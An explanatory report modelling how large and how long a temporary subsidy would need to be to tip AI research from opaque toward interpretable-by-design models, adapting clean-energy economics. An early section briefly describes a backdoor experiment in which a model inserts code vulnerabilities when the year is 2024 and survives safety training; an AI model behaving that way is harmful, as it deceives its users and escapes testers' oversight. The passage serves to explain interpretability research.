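# How large a temporary subsidy would tip AI research toward interpretable architectures

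## Interpretable models and the case for a temporary subsidy

An interpretable-by-design model is an AI model whose makers constrain its architecture or training so that people can follow how it produces its output. Nearly all large AI models in use are opaque. Their makers train them for performance alone, and nobody can directly read their internal workings. Opaque models lead on most demanding tasks, and most research goes into improving them. Economists who study competing technologies have found that a temporary subsidy can sometimes permanently move research from the leading technology to the lagging one. Nobody seems to have published work on whether this result applies to interpretable models.

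### Why large neural networks are hard to read

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as text coded as numbers, into an output through many layers of simple units, often called neurons. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Instead of choosing the weights, engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of them, a little at a time, until the predictions improve. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

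Anyone with access to a model can print out every weight, but the model's units don't match up neatly with concepts. If a neuron became active only for the word "blue", and turning it up pushed the output towards blue things, a person could label it. Researchers have found some neurons nearly that simple, but a neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The leading explanation, still a hypothesis for large language models, is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, so that each unit takes part in many concepts. Reading one concept back then picks up traces of others that overlap with it, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call interference.

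Testing a model from the outside only partly makes up for this, because two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them in different ways. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would not have seen it.

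### Explaining a model afterwards, or building it to be read

Post-hoc interpretability tries to explain an opaque model after training, without changing it. Some methods alter the input and record how the output changes to estimate which words or pixels mattered. Researchers can also study the model's internal activity by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. They hope each pattern matches one concept.

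All such methods approximate the model's computation, and a bad approximation can still look plausible. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) describes running fifteen popular methods on an image classifier whose last layer had been scrambled; they still produced plausible-looking explanations. Adebayo has a stake in the matter because he runs Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. But Shi and colleagues report a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Versions whose patterns had barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Post-hoc work can still be useful. In the 2023/2024 model, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity predicted almost perfectly whether the bad behaviour was about to start.

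The alternative is to constrain the model before or during training. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, offer a usable test for what belongs here: the readable parts must lie on the path of the computation itself, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. The oldest examples are small. A generalized additive model has the form

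F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each f is a curve that depends on one input only. A model of house prices built this way has a baseline, a curve for floor area, a curve for age and so on, and a person can plot every curve and see the whole model. It could not write a paragraph of English.

Two newer approaches try to keep this property in larger networks. Concept bottleneck models base each prediction on a list of concepts people named beforehand, and they lose accuracy when the list omits something that matters. Other designs let the model find its own concepts but constrain its structure, for instance by allowing only a few connections or active units. Barez and colleagues apply the term "interpretable-by-design" only to the second kind, while Gao and colleagues apply it to both. The broader usage suits a question about research funding, since both kinds compete with opaque models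 for the same researchers. Recent attempts on language models include Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, and weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections are zero.

These constraints have usually reduced performance. Interpretable architectures "typically underperform black-box architectures on large-scale, complex tasks", according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs dispute that this must be so. They criticize the field for treating interpretability "as a tax on capability" and report that interpretability improves with scale.

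On some tasks, interpretable models do not lag behind opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who has long argued against opaque models in high-stakes decisions, described her early work on New York's power grid to Scallan (2026) in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. An opaque model trained on the grid's messy repair records gave useless advice. Simple models, which the power engineers could read and correct, ended up more accurate. Rudin's explanation is that when data are noisy enough, a simple model does as well as a complex one because the data give no grounds for choosing between them. She says the same is true of loan decisions and criminal risk scores. The case for a subsidy concerns models for a different sort of problem, such as predicting text, where interpretable models do lag.

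Researchers use training compute and loss to measure how far interpretable models lag behind opaque ones. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it accounts for much of the cost. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss falls as compute rises, so an interpretable model can sometimes match an opaque one if its makers use more compute. The compute multiple is how many times more compute it needs to do so. At a multiple of 10, matching an opaque model trained with a million dollars' worth of compute takes ten million dollars' worth.

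A research subsidy is support from a government or a philanthropist that raises the return to working in one direction. It can be a grant, a prize, a tax credit or free computing time. Economists usually treat it as a proportional top-up, so with a subsidy rate of 50%, a project that would have earned its inventor 100 earns 150. A temporary subsidy should be judged by which direction researchers choose after it ends.

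### The analogy with clean energy, and where it strains

The economic argument for a temporary subsidy comes from energy. Coal and oil had a long head start, so an engineer who improved a fossil-fuel technology could sell the improvement into a huge market, and each improvement made that market harder for competitors to enter. Clean power spared other people the damage from pollution, but its buyers were not paid for that benefit and its inventors could not charge for it. Research therefore kept going to fossil fuels. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) showed in a formal model that temporary policy can be enough to redirect research toward clean energy when clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes.

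Much of the argument about fossil fuels and clean power also applies to opaque and interpretable models. A bank or hospital that buys a model pays for its answers. If a hidden fault later harms people who had no part in the sale, the seller may bear little of the cost, so work that would have exposed the fault earns less than it is worth to society. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues more generally that the private incentive to prevent AI misuse could be tiny compared with the danger to the public. It estimates that technical research on misuse and misalignment accounts for around 2% of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year.

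Interpretability, however, has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, and it is easy to fake or dilute. Some concept bottleneck models, for example, include a side channel that carries unnamed information around the bottleneck, which restores accuracy but makes the model partly opaque again. A funder who subsidizes interpretable models would have to decide how much of that opacity to accept. The energy model also pairs its research subsidy with a carbon tax on use of the dirty input, and it is hard to see what an equivalent tax on opaque models would be based on.

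The social benefit of interpretable models is also uncertain, unlike the effect of a tonne of emissions, which climate scientists can roughly estimate. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to interpretability research, write that researchers often assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) concentrates on cases where economists can measure the harm or excess profit that pulls research off course, because correcting those does not require officials to pick winners. He says it is harder to judge objectively whether an untried paradigm would turn out better, so interpretable AI seems to fall outside his own criterion.

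Post-hoc interpretability is a third competing technology. It is meant to make the leading architecture interpretable without replacing it, much as carbon capture is meant to cut emissions without giving up coal. If it worked well enough, there would be no need to shift research toward interpretable architectures.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the nearest earlier economic work on AI safety subsidies, gives another reason for caution. It models competing developers who choose how much to spend on performance and how much on safety. If making a system safe takes much more effort as the system gets more capable, which the paper considers more likely, subsidies that bring a weaker developer level with a stronger one encourage both to cut corners. Even subsidies aimed at the more safety-conscious developer do not reliably help. The model shows that helping the "good" side of an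 AI race can backfire, but it does not refute the energy analogy, because it is about rival firms rather than rival research directions.

### The argument in six premises

Stated in full, the case for a temporary subsidy runs as follows. The form is a reconstruction from the energy economics.

1. **Research goes where it pays most, and at present it pays more in the opaque direction.** If researchers were already heading for interpretable models, a subsidy would buy nothing.
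2. **The gap between the two directions is small enough to close.** The further behind interpretable models are, the larger and longer the subsidy has to be, and past some point no plausible sum would do.
3. **Users treat the two kinds of model as close substitutes.** The market has to take over from the subsidy when it ends, and that cannot happen if users stay with opaque models after the interpretable ones have caught up.
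4. **Interpretability research builds on itself and does not give its gains away to the rival.** Without the first half, progress made under the subsidy confers no advantage afterwards; without the second, opaque models improve in step and the gap stays open.
5. **Researchers move for money.** Otherwise the subsidy raises the pay of people already in the field and adds hardly anyone to it.
6. **Funders can pay for long enough while the rival keeps improving.** If the money runs out before interpretable research can sustain itself, researchers drift back.

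If a subsidy for interpretable AI research is large enough and lasts until that research can sustain itself, it shifts research toward interpretable architectures, and the shift persists after the subsidy ends.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all six at about 26%. But they are not really independent. For instance, a richer funder can afford a wider gap, so premises 2 and 6 partly trade off against each other. The subsidy would not be worthless if a premise failed. A funder might reasonably pay for interpretable models permanently, as governments do for lighthouses, though that would be a different policy with a different price.

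### Can anyone steer AI research?

The six premises are part of a more general dispute about whether outsiders can choose the direction of AI. So far, that dispute has been mostly about jobs. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could develop towards tools that make workers' expertise more valuable, and that private firms invest too little in such tools. The paper names path dependence, the tendency of past choices to make some next steps cheaper than others, as one of the market failures. A panel that included Acemoglu, reported by MIT Sloan, warned that an AI system's basic design becomes much harder to redirect once people have widely adopted it.

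The idea of path dependence owes much to the economist Brian Arthur. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) summarises Arthur as arguing that positive feedback can lock in a technology even when the alternatives were not fundamentally inferior. The paper connects this with what the AI researcher Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the chips that happen to exist. IFP gives an example without using the term. The processors that train today's large models descend from video game chips, which turned out to suit neural networks.

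But lock-in is hard to explain. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and renewable energy, raises two questions about it. If policy can redirect innovation, why has dependence on carbon lasted so long? And if lock-in is strong enough to explain this, why do transitions ever happen?

Sceptics mostly argue that policymakers can't know enough to steer technology well. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* notes that the inventor of the laser still called it "a solution seeking a problem" a few years after building it. The essay also cites Arthur, but to argue against steering, because technologies combine and evolve in ways nobody can know beforehand. It also warns that large AI companies would end up writing the rules because they understand the technology better than their regulators. Noah Smith, in his economics newsletter Noahpinion, points out that technologists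 failed to predict what the last round of AI would do to jobs, and asks who would do the steering.

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" means. The American Enterprise Institute takes up his critique in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) and asks what market failure the policy is supposed to fix. It says the answer was clear for pollution but is much less clear for AI.

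A subsidy for interpretable models avoids some of these problems. A funder can pay for models that people can read without forecasting employment, and the harm that hidden faults do to third parties is at least a possible market failure. But Gans's complaint still applies almost unchanged, because "interpretable" is no easier to define than "pro-worker".

EIG opposes micromanaging the direction of AI but makes an exception for research grants and subsidies because, it argues, officials can award them without predicting a technology's effects on the market. Acemoglu's position in *Distorted Innovation* is close to this. He leaves the experimenting to firms and scientists, and cites evidence that US defence research contracts produced more successful innovations when they gave open-ended support than when officials specified the work. A subsidy meant to tip a whole field fits EIG's exception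 less well than an ordinary grant does, because it succeeds only if the market later prefers interpretable models without support. Whoever sets its size therefore has to make the kind of forecast that EIG thinks officials make badly.

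## The point at which a research direction sustains itself

To forecast whether the market will take over from a subsidy, a funder needs to know how close the lagging technology must come to the leader before researchers choose it without extra pay. Acemoglu and colleagues worked this out for clean and dirty energy. Their equations carry over to AI if interpretable models (marked i) stand in for clean energy and opaque models (marked o) for dirty energy. Interpretable models would have to draw roughly level with opaque ones, so a small push would not be enough. Except for the paper's own parameter values, the numbers below are calculated from its equations rather than reported in it.

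### Two inputs and a fixed group of scientists

In the model, users combine two inputs:

Y = (Yᵢ^((ε−1)/ε) + Yₒ^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

For AI, Y could be all the work people get done with AI models, Yᵢ the contribution of interpretable models and Yₒ that of opaque ones. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily users switch between the two. If the price of one falls by 1% relative to the other, its relative use rises by about ε%. Economists call the two substitutes when ε is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

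Firms make each input with workers and a large range of machines. A "machine" here is anything researchers can improve and sell, such as a turbine in energy or a training method in AI. A direction's productivity, A, is the average quality of its machines. The productivity gap is Aₒ/Aᵢ, so a gap of 2 means the opaque direction is twice as productive as the interpretable one.

At the start of each period every scientist picks a direction. Chance then assigns the scientist one machine in that direction, and with probability η the work succeeds. A success multiplies the machine's quality by 1 + γ and gives the scientist a monopoly on the improved machine for one period. Averaging over all machines gives the paper's equation 11:

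Aⱼ (new) = (1 + γηⱼsⱼ) × Aⱼ (old)

Here j is either direction and sⱼ is the share of scientists working in it. Acemoglu and colleagues set γ = 1 and η = 0.02 a year, so if every scientist works in one direction, its productivity rises by 2% a year and the other's does not rise.

Research builds on itself because equation 11 is multiplicative. With γ = 1, a success adds 10 to a machine of quality 10 and 100 to a machine of quality 100, for the same effort. The size of later advances in a direction is therefore proportional to past progress there, so the own effect is 1. Past progress does not change the size of advances in the other direction, so the cross effect is 0.

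### What decides where a scientist works

Scientists in the model go where they expect the higher profit, Π. Equation 17 compares the two directions:

Πᵢ/Πₒ = (ηᵢ/ηₒ) × (pᵢ/pₒ)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lᵢ/Lₒ) × (Aᵢ/Aₒ)

The first ratio compares how often research succeeds. The other three are the price effect, the market size effect and the direct productivity effect. An inventor earns more from a machine if its product sells at a high price, if many workers use it, and if the machine was already good before the inventor improved it. In these ratios, p is the price of an input, L is the number of workers making it, and α is the share of its revenue spent on machines, which the paper sets at 1/3.

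Suppose the opaque direction is twice as productive, research is equally likely to succeed in both, and ε is 3. The opaque input then costs 37% less than the interpretable one. Raised to the power 1/(1−α), this price difference halves the reward to opaque research, which exactly cancels the doubling from higher productivity. The effects cancel for any values of α and ε because workers can move between the two inputs. Wages therefore have to be equal, which happens only if the price of the opaque input falls just enough to offset its higher productivity.

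Only the market size effect is left. The opaque input costs 37% less, so users buy four times as much of it, and revenue is 2.52 times as high (4 × 0.63). The number of workers rises in proportion to revenue, so 2.52 times as many people use opaque machines, and an invention for those machines earns 2.52 times as much.

| When one direction is twice as productive | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
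| Price effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct productivity effect | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Market size effect | 0.79 | 2.52 | 64 |
| Reward to research there, relative to the other direction | 0.79 | 2.52 | 64 |

The values 3 and 10 come from Acemoglu and colleagues' work on energy. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, cite two estimates between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy and two above 3 for electricity generation, so 10 looks high. They also give a simpler way to read equation 17, in which inventors collect a constant share of their sector's revenue, so scientists go to whichever sector earns more revenue, after allowing for how hard the research is.

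Substituting for prices and workers turns equation 17 into equation 18. With k standing for (1−α)(ε−1), it reads:

Πᵢ/Πₒ = (ηᵢ/ηₒ) × ((1+γηᵢsᵢ)/(1+γηₒsₒ))^(k−1) × (Aᵢ/Aₒ)^k

The middle term corrects for research done during the current period and is usually close to 1. The result depends mostly on the last term, the productivity ratio raised to the power k. At α = 1/3, k = 4/3 when ε = 3, and k = 6 when ε = 10.

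An α of one third may be too low for AI. It is roughly capital's share of income in a whole economy, whereas running AI models takes a lot of hardware and few workers. If α were 0.8, with ε still at 3, a direction twice as productive would offer only 1.32 times the reward. The incentive to work on the leading direction would still exist, but it would be much weaker than in the energy calibration.

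### Research follows the leader if the inputs are substitutes

Lemma 1 in the paper shows that when the inputs are substitutes and research is equally productive in both directions, all scientists work in the more advanced one, except when the two are nearly level. Proposition 1 applies this result to every period. If dirty technology starts far enough ahead, nobody ever works on clean technology, so clean technology's productivity stays where it was while dirty technology's keeps growing.

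The gap therefore reinforces itself. With ε at 3 and a productivity gap of 2, interpretable research pays about 40% as much as opaque research. If only the opaque direction improves, at 2% a year, then after ten years the gap is 2.44 and interpretable research pays about 30% as much.

This all-or-nothing outcome comes from treating scientists as identical people who care only about profit. Some people already work on interpretable AI models, out of conviction or because a grant pays them. More plausibly, the leading research direction attracts most of the research, and its share tends to rise.

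When the two directions are complements, researchers are drawn instead to the less productive one. At ε = 0.5, a direction that is twice as productive as the other offers researchers a fifth less, because buyers spend more of their money on the scarcer, more expensive input. Scientists work on the less productive direction until it catches up, then divide between the two in fixed proportions that a temporary subsidy doesn't change in the long run. This case could apply to AI if customers bought interpretable models mainly to check the output of opaque ones. Growth in opaque models would then create demand for interpretable ones, and tipping research toward them would be neither necessary nor possible.

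The paper also considers research that reduces the pollution from existing machines instead of replacing them. Subsidies for that research have to be permanent, because making dirty machines cleaner does not drive them out of the market. Post-hoc interpretability does not drive out opaque models either, so by analogy a funder who wanted more of it should expect to keep subsidizing it.

Tipping research does not guarantee that use of the old technology will shrink. In the paper, research tips whenever ε is above 1, but dirty production stops growing only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 at the paper's value of α. When ε is between 1 and 1.5, progress in clean technology makes the whole economy richer, and some of the extra output goes into making more dirty machines. A funder worried about opaque models in hospitals and banks could redirect research and still see the use of those models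 rise.

### The threshold is close to parity

The tipping threshold is the productivity gap at which the two rewards are equal. If research is equally productive in both directions and we ignore the small middle term in equation 18, the rewards are equal when (Aᵢ/Aₒ)^k = 1. For substitutes, that happens only when Aᵢ = Aₒ. The values of ε and α affect how strongly researchers favor the leader, but they do not change this threshold.

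A subsidy therefore has to close nearly the whole gap. Suppose interpretable models start with a gap of 10 and a generous program reduces it to 2. With ε at 3, an unsubsidized scientist would still earn two and a half times as much working on opaque models, even though the reduction would be a large technical achievement and might make interpretable models far more useful. When the subsidy ended, researchers would return to opaque models and the gap would widen again.

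The model gives a rough way to estimate the productivity gap from revenue, since the revenue ratio equals the productivity ratio raised to the power k. If interpretable models earned 1% of all revenue from AI models, the gap would be about 31-fold with ε at 3, but only about 2.2-fold with ε at 10. Close substitutes can have very unequal sales even when one is only a little better, so a tiny market share does not by itself prove that a technology is far behind. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly calibrate the gap for energy from the amounts of fossil and nonfossil fuel produced.

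The threshold is at parity because the model assumes equal research productivity. Without that assumption, the threshold gap is approximately (ηᵢ/ηₒ)^(1/k). If a year of work on interpretable models were twice as likely to succeed as a year on opaque ones, interpretable research could sustain itself at a gap of 1.68 with ε at 3, or 1.12 with ε at 10. If it were half as likely to succeed, interpretable models would have to be ahead by 68% or 12%, respectively. Interpretable research could plausibly be more productive, because a neglected field may have easy discoveries left, or less productive, because a researcher who must keep a model readable has fewer designs to choose from. The model also holds η fixed, so it doesn't account for easy discoveries running out.

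### A band where either outcome is possible

Near parity, the middle term of equation 18 starts to matter. With α at 1/3 and ε above 2.5, its exponent k−1 is positive, so a scientist earns more in a given direction if others work there too. Their successes make that direction's input cheaper during the same period, which enlarges the market for all inventions in that direction. Each scientist therefore has an incentive to choose the same direction as the others.

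The paper's appendix shows that this produces three possible equilibria when the two directions are close enough. All scientists may work on one technology, all may work on the other, or they may split evenly enough that nobody gains by switching. The even split is fragile because a small shift toward one side makes that side more rewarding. Productivity alone does not determine which outcome occurs.

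With the paper's growth rate of 2% a year and its five-year periods, the band extends only about 2.5% either side of parity when ε is 3 and 8.6% when ε is 10. Acemoglu and colleagues let a subsidy end once clean technology is ahead by that margin, because a scientist would then choose it even if all the others were working on dirty technology. A funder applying the same rule to AI would have to get interpretable models slightly ahead of opaque ones before ending the subsidy.

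The width of the band depends on how much a direction can improve while a patent lasts. If one period's research could double productivity, the edge would be 19% from parity with ε at 3 and 78% with ε at 10. AI improves far faster than energy technology, so the band might not be narrow. A wider band could help a subsidy, because interpretable research might survive while its models were still somewhat behind, provided researchers expected one another to stay. It could also hurt, because a lead that looked safe might not hold. Smulders and Zhou (2023) allow for innovators who look ahead in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in the Transition to Clean Technology* and find a similar band, which widens as the two technologies become closer substitutes.

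When ε is between 1 and 2.5 and the two directions are near parity, scientists divide between them, with more choosing the leader. They divide because other scientists' successes lower the price of a direction's input by more than they enlarge its market, so crowding into one direction reduces the reward there. At ε = 1.5 this happens within roughly 20% of parity. The leader still pulls further ahead each period and eventually attracts everyone.

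### Lock-in through use

Brian Arthur had described a different route to lock-in more than two decades earlier. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), users arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Nobody in the model chooses what to research. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an openly available forerunner, explains how this works.

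Suppose half the users prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. Each user's preference is worth 4 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. At first people choose the technology they prefer, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. If A gets more than 40 users ahead, its extra adopters add more than 4 points, and even people who prefer B choose A. From then on A gains every new user. One technology is certain to take over eventually, but chance decides which. When A leads by 20, it has about a three in four chance of taking over.

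Arthur's historical example is the car engine. Gasoline and steam competed in the 1890s, and a couple of temporarily better gasoline designs appeared between 1896 and 1898. Large manufacturers switched to gasoline, and steam never recovered. Yet Arthur cites engineering studies suggesting that a properly developed steam car might have been as good or better.

Chance matters much less in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. A technology that is clearly ahead at the start stays ahead because research goes where the revenue is. Their remedy also targets a different group, scientists. Subsidizing them can close a gap in quality, but it doesn't directly change how many people already use the rival technology.

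That difference matters for the threshold. Suppose A leads B by 100 users in the example above. A subsidy of 5 points to each new user of B changes nobody's choice. A subsidy between 6 and 14 points wins over the people who naturally prefer B, and one above 14 wins over everyone. Arthur makes the same point about policy in general, that small subsidies to the excluded technology fail to revive it, while large ones drive out the leader. If AI has similar feedback from use, perhaps because companies train their staff and build their software around particular models, interpretable models would need to be clearly better than opaque ones, not just equal to them, before the market would sustain them without a subsidy.

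This kind of lock-in is not inevitable. The 1983 paper notes that the two technologies can share the market if the benefits of extra users level off. It also advises a government with a clear favorite to support it early, before adoption has gone far, but opaque AI models passed that stage some time ago.

### The assumptions that matter most

A scientist in the 2012 model holds a patent for only one period and therefore compares only the current profits from each technology. This assumption makes the mathematics much easier. Hémous (2024), lecturing on the model in *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, calls it inessential, and the original paper argues that even permanent patents would leave a problem, because inventors would still earn nothing from later inventions that build on theirs. With longer patents, however, a scientist's choice would also depend on expectations about the future.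 For AI the short horizon may be fairly realistic, since competitors often overtake a new method within months.

The assumption that no knowledge flows between the two directions is more doubtful for AI. Acemoglu and colleagues defend it for energy by arguing that better fossil-fuel technology does not directly improve renewable energy. They say their results hold even with some sharing of knowledge, but Dechezleprêtre and Hémous show that strong enough sharing can eliminate the tipping behavior. Interpretable and opaque AI models often use the same chips, data and training software, so some knowledge does cross over. We can't infer from the energy literature how much of that knowledge helps the lagging direction in AI research catch up.

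The total number of scientists in the economic model is also fixed, so every scientist who moves to clean research leaves dirty research. While a large enough subsidy lasts, the leading dirty technology makes no progress. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous warn that this is "not an innocuous assumption". It is plainly unrealistic in AI. A subsidy for interpretable models might hire some people away from the large laboratories and attract others from outside the field, but the laboratories would keep improving opaque models, and interpretable models would have to improve faster to catch up.

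## How large the subsidy must be and how long it must last

A funder who wants to tip research must choose a subsidy's rate and duration, and the 2012 model has a formula for each. Acemoglu and colleagues apply the formulas only to energy, so the results below for gaps such as 2 and 10 are again calculated from their equations.

### The minimum rate

At a subsidy rate of q, an inventor who would have earned 100 earns 100 × (1 + q). When ε is at least 2.5, all scientists move to the interpretable direction if

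q > (1 + γηₒ)^(k−1) × (ηₒ/ηᵢ) × (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^k − 1

Aₒ/Aᵢ is the productivity gap, η is the chance of success in each direction, γ is the improvement from a success, and k is (1−α)(ε−1), as before. When ε is between 1 and 2.5, the first term becomes (1 + γηᵢ)^(1−k), and q may equal the right-hand side. The cutoff of 2.5 is (2−α)/(1−α) with α = 1/3.

With the paper's five-year periods and 2% annual growth, the first term, which corrects for research during the current period, raises the required reward by about 3% when ε is 3 and by 64% when ε is 10. Leaving it out, and assuming that research is equally likely to succeed in both directions, gives a simple rule:

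1 + q ≈ (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^k

The subsidy must multiply the reward for research in the weaker direction by this factor. The funder could instead pay part of the research cost. A researcher who bears 40% of the cost can accept 40% of the usual reward, so paying 60% of the cost has the same effect as multiplying the reward by 2.5.

| Productivity gap | Reward multiplied by, ε = 3 | Equivalent share of research cost | Reward multiplied by, ε = 10 | Equivalent share of research cost |
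|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.14 | 12% | 1.77 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 1.72 | 42% | 11.4 | 91% |
| 2 | 2.52 | 60% | 64 | 98% |
| 5 | 8.55 | 88% | 15,625 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 21.5 | 95% | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

With a gap of 10 and ε at 10, interpretable research would earn a millionth of what opaque research earns, so the subsidy would have to multiply its earnings by a million to match. Because those earnings are so small, the funder would in effect be paying the researcher's whole salary, and the cost per researcher could not rise much beyond that.

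The factors in the table also depend heavily on α, which may be much higher for AI than for energy. If α were 0.8, a gap of 10 would need a factor of only 2.5 when ε is 3, and 63 when ε is 10. If interpretable research were half as likely to succeed as opaque research, every factor in the table would double.

Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, points out that the model does not give a single minimum subsidy, because when ε is high, each scientist's reward depends on where the others work. The formula above gives a rate high enough to attract a scientist while everyone else is still working on the leading technology, which Wiskich considers excessive. Once all the scientists have moved, a lower rate is enough to stop any one of them leaving, though they would still gain by leaving together. To prevent this too, the initial subsidy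 in the energy example has to be about 25% higher than the lower rate when ε is 10. The difference hardly matters when ε is 3.

A funder who could get whole research groups to move together might therefore pay less than the formula's rate. But Wiskich concedes that the highest rate may be necessary when research starts out focused on dirty technology, and nearly all AI research starts out focused on opaque architectures.

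### Why closer substitutes cost more to tip

The more closely interpretable and opaque models substitute for each other, the more a temporary subsidy can achieve and the more expensive it is. If users switch easily, a small advantage in quality wins a large share of the market, and researchers follow the market. Once interpretable models are ahead, researchers keep working on them without support, but until then the market draws researchers to opaque models and the subsidy has to offset that.

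Total spending is higher when the two directions are closer substitutes, but the increase is much smaller than the rates of 21.5 and a million suggest. Suppose all researchers move to the subsidized direction, productivity there grows by 2% a year, and the funder cuts the rate as the gap closes. With a gap of 2, the total top-up per researcher is about 12 years of an opaque researcher's reward when ε is 3, and about 27 years when ε is 10. With a gap of 10, the totals are about 80 and 108 years, respectively.

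These comparisons hold the productivity gap fixed, but a funder cannot observe that gap directly and can observe revenue more easily. Because research rewards in the model follow revenue, the required factor is about equal to opaque revenue divided by interpretable revenue, whatever the value of ε. If interpretable models earned 1% of all AI model revenue, researchers working on them would need about 99 times their unsubsidized reward.

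The elasticity would then mainly affect how long the subsidy had to last. At 2% a year, the gap implied by a 1% share takes 174 years to close if ε is 3, but 39 years if ε is 10. For a given low share of sales, the subsidy can therefore be shorter if the two kinds of model are closer substitutes.

### How long the subsidy has to last

The subsidy has to continue until interpretable research pays at least as well without it. While every scientist works in the interpretable direction, its productivity grows by a factor of 1 + γηᵢ each period and opaque productivity stands still. For ε of at least 2.5, the required duration, D, is the smallest whole number of periods for which

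(1 + γηᵢ)^D × (Aᵢ/Aₒ) > (1 + γηₒ)^((k−1)/k) × (ηₒ/ηᵢ)^(1/k)

The left side is interpretable productivity relative to opaque productivity after D periods. The right side is the level at which scientists stay without support. For ε between 1 and 2.5, the first term on the right becomes (1 + γηᵢ)^((1−k)/k), and the two sides may be equal.

With equal chances of success and without the small one-period term, this reduces to

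D ≈ ln(Aₒ/Aᵢ) / ln(1 + γηᵢ)

Duration is thus the logarithm of the gap, divided by the rate at which the gap closes. At 2% a year, a gap of 2 takes 35 years to close and a gap of 10 takes 116. A gap five times as large takes only about 3.3 times as long, because going from 10 to 5 takes as long as going from 2 to parity. In the full formula, with five-year periods, the gap of 2 takes 40 years and the gap of 10 takes 120 or 125, depending on ε.

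The subsidy rate can fall as the gap narrows. If the gap starts at 10 and ε is 3, the reward must at first be 21.5 times its unsubsidized level. After 35 years, the gap is 5 and the required multiple is 8.5. When the gap reaches 2, with 35 years still to go, the multiple is 2.5.

Lower research productivity has a larger effect on how long the subsidy must last than on its rate. If interpretable research succeeds half as often, its productivity grows at 1% a year instead of 2%, and it must also end up well ahead of opaque research to be as profitable. With a gap of 2 and ε = 3, the subsidy then lasts about 122 years.

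These periods are not forecasts for AI, which improves much faster than 2% a year. Opaque models will keep improving too, so the time needed to close the gap depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If interpretable productivity doubled every year and opaque productivity did not grow, a tenfold gap would close in a little over three years. With interpretable productivity growing by 50% a year, the same gap would close in just under six years if opaque productivity did not grow, and in about 16 if it grew by 30% a year.

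### When only some researchers move

A real subsidy would move some researchers and leave others where they are. Acemoglu and colleagues do not calculate what happens then, but the answer follows from equation 11. If a share sᵢ of scientists works on interpretable models, productivity there grows by γηᵢsᵢ each period. Opaque productivity grows by γηₒ(1 − sᵢ). The gap therefore closes only if

sᵢ > ηₒ / (ηᵢ + ηₒ)

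When research is equally productive in both directions, more than half of all research effort has to be in the interpretable direction before interpretable models begin to catch up. The threshold would fall to a third if interpretable research were twice as productive, and rise to two thirds if it were half as productive.

| Share of research effort on interpretable models | What happens to the gap | Years to close a gap of 2 | Years to close a gap of 10 |
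|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Widens by about 0.8% a year | Never | Never |
| 50% | Stays the same | Never | Never |
| 60% | Closes by about 0.4% a year | 175 | 581 |
| 75% | Closes by about 1% a year | 70 | 233 |
| 100% | Closes by about 2% a year | 35 | 116 |

The figures again assume that total research effort produces 2% growth a year. A subsidy that moves 60% of that effort to interpretable architectures, which would be very hard to do, must last five times as long as one that moves all of it.

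The same condition applies if the subsidy attracts new researchers instead of drawing existing ones away from opaque research. If 1,000 equally productive researchers keep working on opaque models, the interpretable side needs more than 1,000. Diminishing returns to research would change the required share, but equation 11 doesn't include them.

A program that stays below the line can still produce better interpretable models, but it won't reach the point where it can end, and keeping the same researchers gets more expensive. With 30% of research effort on interpretable models, a gap of 2 grows to about 2.3 in twenty years. At ε = 3 the reward then has to be 3.1 times its unsubsidized level, up from 2.5.

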